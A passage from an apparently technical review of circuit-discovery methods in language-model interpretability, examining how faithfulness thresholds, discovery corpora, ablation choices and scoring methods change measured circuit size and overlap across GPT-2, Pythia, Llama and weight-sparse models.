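The percentages in the second column are not all on the same scale, because Bertolazzi and colleagues report the share of the logit difference recovered instead of a normalized score. If the empty circuit's logit difference is exactly the negative of the model's, a normalized score of F corresponds to a recovered share of 2F − 1. Normalized thresholds of 85% and 80% then correspond to recovering only 70% and 60% of the logit difference, which are fairly low standards for a circuit that is supposed to explain the behaviour.

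Bertolazzi and colleagues' circuits are small despite the strict band, partly because each circuit covers a single template, so every prompt has the same length and structure. They also scored edges separately at each token position, which Haklay and colleagues had found can greatly reduce the number of edges a circuit needs.

### A standard model and a robust model

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tests whether a model with simpler internal representations also has smaller circuits, and shows how the choice of threshold affects the comparison.

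Elimadi further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens of web text from OpenWebText. The standard copy had ordinary training. The robust copy had adversarial training, in which half of the loss came from inputs that an attack had altered to make the model's predictions as bad as possible. The attack shifted each token's vector by up to 10% of the average vector length. After training, the attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.64 nats and the robust model's by 0.36. The two were almost equally accurate on indirect object identification (IOI), at 99.6% and 99.4%.

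The robust model's representations were simpler by several measures. One measure counted the active features in sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. On the IOI prompts, the robust model had 1,196 active features at the relevant positions, and the standard model had 1,612. If simpler representations led to simpler circuits, the robust model should also have needed fewer edges.

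Elimadi ranked all 32,491 edges by the absolute value of their EAP-IG scores, using 200 prompts and name-swapped counterfactuals, and then measured faithfulness at 16 circuit sizes, from one edge to the whole model. The table gives the smallest of these sizes that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
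| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a faithfulness threshold of 70%, the standard model has the smaller circuit. At 85% the two circuits are the same size, and at 95% the robust model needs an eighth as many edges as the standard model. Elimadi counts a set of edges as a circuit only if it reaches 85%, and so treats the 70% result as a comparison between two sets that don't qualify as circuits.

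The ratios of 4 and 8 are approximate because the grid of tested sizes is coarse. If the curves rise steadily between them, the standard model needs between 2 and 8 times as many edges at 90%, and between 4 and 16 times as many at 95%. But the curves don't always rise steadily, as Elimadi's raw scores show.

| Edges | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
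| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The robust model meets the 95% faithfulness threshold with 2,000 edges, misses it with 4,000 and meets it again with 8,000. Under the stricter rule that all larger circuits must also meet the threshold, it needs 8,000 edges and the standard model still needs 16,000, so the difference shrinks from eightfold to twofold. The sizes at 90% are the same under both rules.

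At 90%, the standard model's curve is nearly flat. Its faithfulness rises by only 0.02 between 2,000 and 8,000 edges, so a small error in the scores can greatly change the measured circuit size. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of IOI prompts could span up to 50 percentage points. With that much variation, an average over 200 prompts would have a standard error of around 2.6 points. If the standard model's scores were one point higher, it would reach 90% with 2,000 edges, and if they were two points lower, it would need 16,000. Elimadi did not repeat the measurement on other samples of prompts.

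Elimadi also calculated the area under each faithfulness curve on a logarithmic size scale, which was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one. The standard model's lead comes entirely from circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges, most of which are nearly useless. Above 1,000 edges, the robust model has the larger area. Plotting the same scores against the share of edges on a linear scale, as CPR does, reverses the order, with areas of about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one. Reporting an area therefore still involves an arbitrary choice of scale, which determines how much each circuit size counts.

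Further experiments support a difference at high faithfulness. Elimadi trained five more models with weaker attacks, less weight on the attacked inputs in the loss, or both. All six adversarially trained models reached 90% faithfulness with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000, although two had failed a check on whether their robustness was genuine. The six comparisons are not fully independent because they all use the same standard model, and an unusually flat curve for that model would affect all of them.

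A second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text called FineWeb, provides a new standard model.

| Faithfulness | Standard model, FineWeb | Robust model, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model again needs fewer edges at 90% and 95% faithfulness. It also needs fewer at 70%, where the standard model needed fewer in the first pair, so that earlier result seems to have been specific to that pair. FineWeb was used only for training, and both pairs did the same IOI task, so this comparison doesn't test whether a different discovery corpus would change the circuit sizes.

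Elimadi is an independent researcher who studied one small model, and the standard and robust models perform equally well only on IOI. When picking a later year, the robust model needed 2,000 edges to reach 95% faithfulness and the standard one needed 8,000, but the robust model was also worse at the task, which could itself make its circuit smaller. The evidence that adversarial training reduces circuit size is therefore suggestive. There is much stronger evidence that the threshold can change the outcome of a comparison, because this depends only on the two curves having different shapes.

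### Weight-sparse and dense models at equal loss

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also compared circuit sizes, but at a fixed level of task performance instead of faithfulness. They trained transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This left each neuron with only a few connections, so the researchers expected each behaviour to use a smaller and more separate part of the model.

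They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained masks to find the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its mean over the training data, and counted each nonzero weight between two nodes of the circuit as an edge.

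When they compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. The ratio was roughly the same whatever loss they required, so this comparison doesn't depend on the threshold the way Elimadi's does.

Part of the difference follows from how edges are defined. Each nonzero weight between two nodes counts as an edge, and nearly all weights in a dense model are nonzero, so the same number of nodes has many more edges. The edge count still matters to anyone who has to examine the connections, but the ratio of 16 doesn't show that the dense model uses 16 times as many neurons.

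*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) repeated the comparison on two-layer models trained on simple children's stories, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and a simplified version of IOI. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The original result therefore mostly holds when circuit size is measured in nodes.

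The same experiments cast doubt on whether these circuits describe the models. The researcher made up a task with no sensible solution, in which "when leo went to the woods," should continue with "is" and "when rita went to the woods," with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is some reassurance. But since the search can find a small circuit for a task the model doesn't perform, it can also find the wrong circuit for a real task.

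Some circuits solved real tasks using a different mechanism from the full model's. In the full model, one attention head picked out the name in the sentence. The pronoun circuit had lost the parts that direct this head's attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. Other nodes changed function, such as one in a circuit for the question task that separated questions from statements, which it did not do in the full model.

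The simplified IOI task gives the clearest evidence of a mismatch. In a prompt such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The prompts used for discovery always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The researcher ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss of 0.15. When both names had the same gender, many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model gave it 81% on average. These circuits had evidently learned the second rule, which the model can't have been relying on.

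All 77 circuits passed the same threshold on the discovery task, so the threshold did not distinguish the two rules. A threshold on agreement with the full model would not have helped much on the same prompts, because both rules give the model's usual answer on them. Scoring the circuits on prompts with two names of the same gender revealed the difference.

The sizes also depended heavily on how removed nodes were replaced. The researcher set them to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits than using means, and estimated that the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes with means, instead of 10 with zeros. A commenter who ran similar experiments reported that means usually gave the smaller circuits, so neither choice reliably produces smaller circuits.

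Normalization reduced the circuit sizes further. Before producing its logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. A small circuit writes less to the stream, so the model scales it up more, which turns a weak signal for the right answer into a strong one. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. In one sparse model, this made the circuits behave more like the full model on names of the same gender, but in another it made them behave less like it, so fixing the scaling doesn't reliably solve the problem.

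These results don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong, because the researcher used different models and tasks, and replaced components with zeros instead of means. Gao and colleagues also have evidence that at least one of their circuits describes the full model. In their account, the model closes a list with one bracket or two depending on a signal from the opening brackets, averaged over all the preceding text. They predicted that very long lists would dilute this signal and cause mistakes, and the full model did make these mistakes. But they chose the circuits they studied in this detail for their apparent simplicity, and removed some unnecessary nodes by hand. The later experiments call into question the automatic search, which produced the average of 16 across all 20 tasks. Gao and colleagues say that replacing components with means is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

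Another commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which components outside the circuit to ablate. The circuit passes only if it still works under the most damaging choice, so it can't depend on removing components whose effects happen to cancel. This is closer to the tests Hadad and colleagues ran on image classifiers. It would probably lead to larger circuits, and nobody yet knows whether the weight-sparse models would keep their advantage.

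### Is a single threshold enough?

The requirement that a circuit recover 85% of a behaviour has no theoretical basis. Punzo et al. and Pomerants et al. took the figure from earlier work, and Elimadi's results show that conclusions can depend on it. A researcher who measures the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size before choosing a threshold can often choose one that favours their preferred conclusion.

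The threshold's effect on circuit size depends on how steeply faithfulness rises with the number of edges. In Elimadi's standard model, raising the threshold from 85% to 95% increases the circuit from 1,000 edges to 16,000. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' study, the 53-edge circuit for wrong final answers was almost perfectly faithful. Keeping only the 49 edges it shared with the circuit for wrong sums lowered its faithfulness to 82.5%, so thresholds of 80% and 99% would give nearly the same circuit size.

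The intended use can also narrow the choice of threshold. Someone looking for the main steps of a mechanism may accept 80%, but someone who wants to rule out other mechanisms needs a much higher level. A threshold is of little use if it requires more precision than the data allow. If prompts vary as much as in Miller and colleagues' tests, an average over 1,000 of them has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the 1-point margin on either side of 100% in a band from 99% to 101%.

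A ranking of models can change with the threshold and still be valid. When two faithfulness curves cross, one model is more compressible at low faithfulness and the other at high faithfulness. Any single number, including the area under the curve, hides this difference. When the curves don't cross, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison, every threshold gives the same order.

Reporting sizes at several thresholds addresses most of these problems. Readers can see whether the order changes between thresholds, and a researcher who names the thresholds before seeing the results can't as easily select a convenient one. The full curve also shows details that the thresholds miss, such as the dip in Elimadi's robust model, and it requires no extra scoring because the researcher has already scored every circuit on the grid. Elimadi published both the five thresholds and the scores behind them, so readers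 can check that the eightfold difference at 95% shrinks to twofold under a stricter rule.

Reporting circuit size at more thresholds can't correct a poor measure of faithfulness. The 77 circuits in the simplified IOI experiment would have looked equally good on the discovery prompts at many levels of loss. Researchers can find that kind of error only by changing the ablation or the scoring corpus.

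## How the corpus changes which circuit is found

Most discovery methods score each component on every prompt in the discovery corpus and average the results. If s(e; x) is the score of edge e on prompt x, the edge's score on a corpus D is

s_D(e) = (1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} s(e; x)

If a share p of the prompts are of type A and the rest are of type B, this becomes

s_D(e) = p · s_A(e) + (1 − p) · s_B(e)

where s_A and s_B are the edge's average scores on each type. The ranking therefore depends on p, even though the model stays the same. Suppose edge a matters only for type A and scores 0.10 there, edge b matters only for type B and scores 0.04 there, and edge c scores 0.05 on both. In an even mixture their averages are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.05, so a circuit of two edges consists of a and c. If only 20% of the prompts are of type A, the averages are 0.02, 0.032 and 0.05, and the circuit consists of b and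 c.

Scores with opposite signs on the two types can also cancel out, as they can across token positions. Prompts with large scores contribute more to the average, so a task on which patching changes the logits a lot can dominate the average even when it supplies a minority of the prompts. ACDC and learned masks average the KL divergence or loss over the corpus rather than edge scores, so the mixture affects them too.

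### Two tasks in one corpus

Rai and colleagues built corpora that combine two tasks. One pair was addition, such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, which means naming the object in a given box. They ran EAP-IG, kept 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B, and measured normalized faithfulness on held-out prompts from each task.

| Discovery corpus | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
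|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, but a single circuit found on the mixed corpus works on both. A researcher who thought of the corpus as one task would find a faithful circuit and have no reason to suspect that it contained two mechanisms.

The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. 28% of its edges are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. Since all three circuits keep the same number of edges, the mixed one has only about 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it does equally well at addition. At 5%, the addition circuit must have included many edges that addition didn't need, which is why a circuit of the same size could also handle a second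 task. Comparing circuit sizes at equal faithfulness would be more likely to reveal the mixture, because a circuit for two separate mechanisms should need more edges than a circuit for either one.

The pattern held for all ten combinations of a model and a pair of tasks tested with EAP-IG, and no circuit found on an even mixture scored below 0.46 on either task. An uneven mixture can also work. One experiment in GPT-2 Small combined indirect object identification (IOI) with completing a repeated sequence. A circuit found only on repeated sequences scored −0.47 on IOI. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the corpus, the circuit reached 88% of the score of IOI's own circuit, and at 40% it matched that circuit's score.

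With plain EAP, two of nine combinations did not show the effect. The circuit from the mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so discovery mostly captured addition and missed entity binding. Scoring each task separately reveals that failure, but it can't reveal that a circuit contains both mechanisms, because such a circuit does well on both tests.

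### Two samples of the same kind of text

Different samples of the same kind of text can lead to different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls this resampling variance. For each task, the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each set, and measured the edge overlap between the circuits as Kisako and colleagues did.

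Comparing circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts gives a baseline for judging other differences. Rai and colleagues found an overlap of 0.58 between such circuits, whereas two random selections of 5% of edges would have an overlap of 0.026. An overlap of 0.5 between circuits for two different tasks is therefore close to the overlap between two circuits for the same task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues reran ACDC on three fresh samples of each kind of prompt, for a task of copying a repeated sequence. Circuits from different samples had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest of their five Pythia models but 0.39 in the largest, where only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits. But a circuit from one sample did just as well on test prompts from another, with 99% to 102% of its original accuracy on average, so many of the edges that differ must be interchangeable.

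"Demystifying Variance" proposes a scoring method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), that makes circuits more stable. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, so every step between the two prompts gets the same weight, even if the activation changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change during that step:

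Σ_k (∂M/∂a)_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Let M be the task metric and a the activation, and suppose a changes in two steps. In the first, a rises from 0 to 0.9 and M rises by the same amount. In the second, a rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and M stays flat. The true effect is 0.9. CEAP gives 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, while EAP-IG gives 1.0 × (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

The paper proves that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching would, while EAP-IG may not. In tests on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful. But a stable method can still repeat the same error, and one that approximates patching will consistently miss components that have backups.

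The same paper examines why a circuit that is faithful on average can score very badly on some prompts. The scores varied just as much when the researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt, so the variation doesn't seem to come from averaging edge scores across prompts. For one subject-verb agreement template in GPT-2 Small, most prompts scored close to 1, but one score was about 20 away from 1. The extreme scores came mainly from prompts where the full model's output hardly differed from its output on the counterfactual, which made the denominator of the faithfulness score close to zero. Before division, the gap between the circuit and the model tended to be smaller on these prompts.

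Part of the variation between prompts is real. When changing the prompt has a large effect on the model's output, a few top edges account for most of that effect. When the effect is small, it is spread more evenly over many edges, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges captures a smaller share of it.

### Different wordings of one task

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks to see whether a task keeps the same circuit when its prompts change. Some variants made the task more complex, such as IOI with three people. Others changed the syntax, for example by reordering the names, or the subject matter, for example by replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y". They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then ran transfer tests, which score one variant's circuit on another variant's prompts.

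A circuit will rarely score exactly as well as the one found on the target variant, so they needed a rule for what counts as a failure. For each variant they resampled the 200 test prompts twice, with replacement, scored the variant's own circuit on both resamples, and noted the difference. They did this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor, ε. The transfer from variant i to variant j fails if

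f(C_j; D_j) − f(C_i; D_j) > max(ε_i, ε_j)

where f(C; D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on prompts D. The median noise floor was 5.6 percentage points. They excluded one pair because its floor was about 122 points, owing to another denominator near zero. That left 136 pairs across three models.

| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
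| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that fail in both directions as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Three of these come from changing names to letters in IOI, one each in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Another three compare entity-binding prompts that ask about the last of eight boxes with prompts that ask about an earlier box.

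Some of the seven pairs are much clearer than others. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for names falls 27 points short on letters, and the circuit for letters falls 13 points short on names, against a noise floor of 4 points. But for the fourth and last boxes in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two shortfalls is 5.9 points, just above the floor of 5.3. Two other pairs also have one shortfall that is less than 2.5 points above the floor.

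The noise test also doesn't measure how much the score would change if the same method found a circuit from a new sample of the same variant's prompts, because it resamples only the prompts used for scoring. On IOI prompts with both name orders, a GPT-2 Small circuit found on such prompts scores 0.73, while a circuit found on only one of the orders scores 0.85. The circuit found on a variant can evidently score well below the best one available, so a shortfall of 6 points is hard to interpret.

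The rule also counts low scores as failures but not scores that exaggerate the model's behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B, the eight-box circuit's score of 1.98 on two-box prompts counts as a successful transfer, although the two-box circuit's score of 1.11 on the same prompts is much closer to the model's behaviour. Some of the 86 one-way results might be failures in both directions if exaggeration counted as failure.

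"Demystifying Variance" reports a more extreme effect of wording. The researchers used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, written in several templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in other combinations of task and model. The paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways.

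The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Near-zero overlap is far below what resampling normally produces, so the model very probably does use different connections for the two groups of templates. But overlap doesn't measure how many mechanisms there are, and the model could handle an unlimited number of wordings with a handful of them. The paper does give one example of a practical failure. When the researchers took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, the model became more likely to produce singular verbs. Anyone editing a circuit to change a model's behaviour should therefore test the edit on wordings outside the discovery corpus.

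Because weight-sparse models have smaller circuits, the researchers also tested whether these models use the same circuit for more templates. They used the models that Gao and colleagues had trained on Python code. As the share of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates of a task overlapped more. But for the task of closing a string with the right quotation mark, overlap with circuits for other tasks rose about as much. The sparser models may have fewer parts for circuits to use, so the extra overlap isn't good evidence that they solve a task in a more unified way.

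### Grouping prompts before discovery

One remedy for mixed corpora is to separate the prompts before averaging their scores. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery, and they automate it in four steps:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Compress these lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt and sort the prompts into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.
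4. Run the usual discovery method on each cluster.

This worked well when the corpus combined different tasks. In all three such mixtures, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. In GPT-2 Small, the algorithm divided a mixture of IOI and repeated sequences into seven clusters. Circuits from the IOI clusters scored near zero on almost all the repeated sequences, and vice versa. As a control, the researchers divided the same corpus at random. The resulting circuits worked on both tasks, as did the circuit from the undivided mixture.

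Within a single task, the results are weaker. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, between 87% and 100% of prompts landed in a cluster dominated by their own variant, compared with 50% for a random split. But the circuits from these clusters showed a clear division of labour for only four of the seven pairs, and a random split also produced some division of labour for two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than chance. The method for choosing the number of clusters automatically split these corpora too finely, so the researchers had to tell the algorithm how many variants there were, which someone with an unfamiliar corpus wouldn't know.

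Faults in the edge scores also affect the clustering. Two prompts may have different scores because the model processes them differently, or because the method happened to give high scores to different but interchangeable edges. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

### Rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the corpus without changing the task. Each prompt lists five words, then a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and the model has to predict the target. The task works with any words, so they could vary how common the words were in Pythia's training data. They used four frequency bands, each with 703 lowercase words and the same distribution of word lengths. A fifth, control condition drew from all four bands in proportion to word frequency. With five models and three samples per condition,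 this gave 75 circuits.

Overlap was slightly lower between frequency bands than within them, by 0.013 to 0.032. The difference was statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps. A researcher who looked only at edges might conclude that the model has special connections for rare words.

The circuits were nonetheless almost as accurate on other bands as on their own, with an average drop of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. In Pythia-1.4b, for example, accuracy was 86% on other bands and 88% on the circuit's own band. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. Edges found in only one condition had 0% accuracy by themselves, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three samples. The researchers call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialized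 but do the same job.

The paper expresses the result as transfer efficiency. The researchers start with the edges shared by all five conditions, add edges from one band's circuit, and divide the average gain in accuracy on the other bands by the gain on that band. This ratio rises from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest because the shared edges alone recover less of the task accuracy in larger models, which makes the gains larger. The accuracy gap between the circuit's own band and the other bands stays about the same, so the rise doesn't mean that circuits transfer better in larger models. The paper describes the added edges as those unique to one band, but the reported gains equal the whole gap between the shared edges and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added all the circuit's edges outside the shared set, which makes it a transfer test of entire circuits.

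Accuracy depends on the direction of transfer, which the averages do not show. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. However, the size differences are small, such as 4.9% of edges against 4.1% in Pythia-410m, and in Pythia-70m the common-word circuits are larger, so the researchers overstate the pattern when they describe rare-word circuits as systematically larger. When they repeated the experiment with subject-verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

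The repetition did support their main conclusion. Circuits for subject-verb agreement lost at most 1.9 points on other bands, and only Pythia-410m had a statistically significant loss.

The small advantage on a circuit's own band might still be real specialization. The researchers argue against this because the advantage was not significant when they used zero or mean ablation instead of resampling. But zero ablation reduced the circuits of the three largest models to near chance, so it could hardly have detected an advantage in them. With mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but too variable to be significant. These checks don't rule out a weak effect of word frequency.

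They also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band gave almost the same result as swaps between bands. But these swaps were in late layers, where the model may already have computed the target word. The swaps show that the model represents its answer in the same format for rare and common words, but they are weaker evidence that it computes the answer in the same way.

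### A test with two known mechanisms

A failure to find specialization is informative only if the method can detect specialization that exists, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue at the start of the prompt, the model has to either copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer it memorized during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall of the memorized answer, while disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers impaired recall but not copying. This test did not use circuit discovery, so it provided independent evidence of two mechanisms.

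The circuits ACDC then found behaved as expected. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected by chance for circuits of those sizes. Their accuracy on the other rule was 58%, close to guessing between the two rules' answers.

This is a good check that the method can detect two fully separate mechanisms, but weaker evidence that it can detect partial specialization, such as a few extra heads that help with rare words. On the copying task, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test also treated each edge as the same at every token position, so it could not detect a band that used the same edges at different positions.

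### Circuit size across the Pythia models

The same experiments might seem to show that larger models compress better. These figures are for the control circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to choose each model's ACDC threshold. The number of edges kept is the product of the two columns before it.

| Model | Edges in the model | Share kept | Edges kept | KL from the full model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
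| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 32.9% | 440 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,400 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,500 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.4% | 940 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,100 | 0.50 |

The share of edges kept mostly falls as the models grow, but the KL divergence doubles, so the five circuits aren't equally faithful. Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m are a fairer comparison because their KL values are almost equal. The Pythia-410m circuit has two and a half times as many edges as the Pythia-160m circuit, but they make up about a third as large a share of the model's edges. Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b differ in the same way, so at roughly equal faithfulness, the model with the larger graph needs more edges for this task.

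### Components that every task needs

If two tasks have overlapping circuits, they may share a mechanism, or they may both depend on components that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani tried to tell these explanations apart in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of components by score. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts.

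To measure how consistent a circuit is, they calculated how much of each prompt's own selection it covers. To measure how specific it is, they ablated it and compared the damage to its own task with the average damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits. A specificity gap of zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than any other task's circuit. These are their results with EAP-IG:

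| Components | Median coverage of a prompt's selection | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their task. Neuron circuits are task-specific, but very few of the neurons the method selects for any one prompt recur across prompts. The pattern was similar with RelP, though the gap for heads and MLP blocks was larger, at 5.4 points.

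MLP blocks explain much of why the circuits are consistent but unspecific. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is only 23 components, and MLP blocks make up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in both Gemma models. If MLP blocks fill nearly all the places whatever the prompt, the circuits will differ little between prompts or between tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components are in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the beginning-of-text marker.

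Overlap also depends heavily on the scoring method, even more than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

### When a different circuit means a different mechanism

Across these studies, edge overlap poorly predicts whether one circuit can perform another's function. The first, third and fourth rows below come from Rai and colleagues, and the others come from Bayat Makou and colleagues.

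| Texts compared | Edge overlap | Does each circuit work on the other texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of two and of three numbers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | Yes, as well as the other texts' own circuit |
| Words of different frequency, Pythia-1.4b | 0.37 | Mostly, with 86% accuracy against 88% |
| First and last box in a list, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | No, by 39 and 18 points |
| Names and letters in IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | No, by 27 and 13 points |
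| Copying and memorized rule, small transformers | 0.21 | No, with 58% accuracy against almost 100% |

The circuits for sums share fewer edges than the circuits for boxes, yet only the circuits for sums are interchangeable. The overlaps aren't strictly comparable across studies, because the methods and models differ, but the two Llama rows are from the same model and method. A very low overlap, like the one between template groups in "Demystifying Variance", is a good reason to suspect two mechanisms. An overlap between 0.3 and 0.6 isn't enough to tell whether there is one mechanism or two.

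Transfer is a better test because it measures what the circuits do. It works best when researchers also find several circuits for each set of texts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, to see how much circuits for the same texts differ. They should also evaluate circuits at the edge level rather than the source level.

Failure in one direction is weak evidence of a second mechanism. In Pythia-1.4b, the drop to 72% when common-word circuits were tested on rare words could well count as a one-way failure under Rai and colleagues' rule. A simpler explanation is that both kinds of words use the same mechanism and rare words need more of it. The same may be true of many of the 86 one-way pairs, especially where one variant is a harder version of the other.

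Success in both directions doesn't prove that the two corpora rely on a single mechanism either. If each corpus contains some addition and some entity binding, each circuit will include both mechanisms and so will work on the other corpus's prompts. A large circuit size limit makes this more likely, since it leaves room for edges that only a few of the prompts need.

Removing parts from the full model can separate these cases. If knocking out one set of components hurts performance only on the first kind of prompt, and knocking out another set hurts it only on the second, the model must process the two kinds at least partly in different ways. The two-rule transformers passed this test before Bayat Makou and colleagues ran any circuit discovery. Among the ordinary tasks, names and letters in IOI are the best candidate for two mechanisms, because circuits fail to transfer in either direction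 in three models. The next step would be to remove from the full model the edges that only the letter circuit contains, and test whether it can still choose correctly between names such as Mary and John.

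## How the corpus changes the score of the same circuit

A circuit's faithfulness score can change a lot while the circuit itself stays exactly the same, because the score is an average over the scoring corpus. Suppose a circuit nearly matches the full model on easy tokens, with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, but is far from it on hard tokens, with a divergence of 1.0. If 10% of the tokens in a corpus are hard, the average is

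0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 1.0 = 0.109 nats

If only 1% are hard, it is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1.0 ≈ 0.020 nats

With a limit of 0.05 nats, the circuit fails on the first corpus and passes on the second. If p is the share of hard tokens, the average is 0.01 + 0.99p, so the circuit passes on any corpus with less than about 4% hard tokens.

A token is "hard" here if the circuit predicts it poorly, even if the full model predicts it well. For example, when a passage repeats an unusual name, the full model might copy it from earlier in the text, giving it a probability of 99%. If the circuit lacks the heads that do the copying and gives the name a probability of 1%, the divergence at that token is at least 4.5 nats.

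### Predictable text makes a model look more compressible

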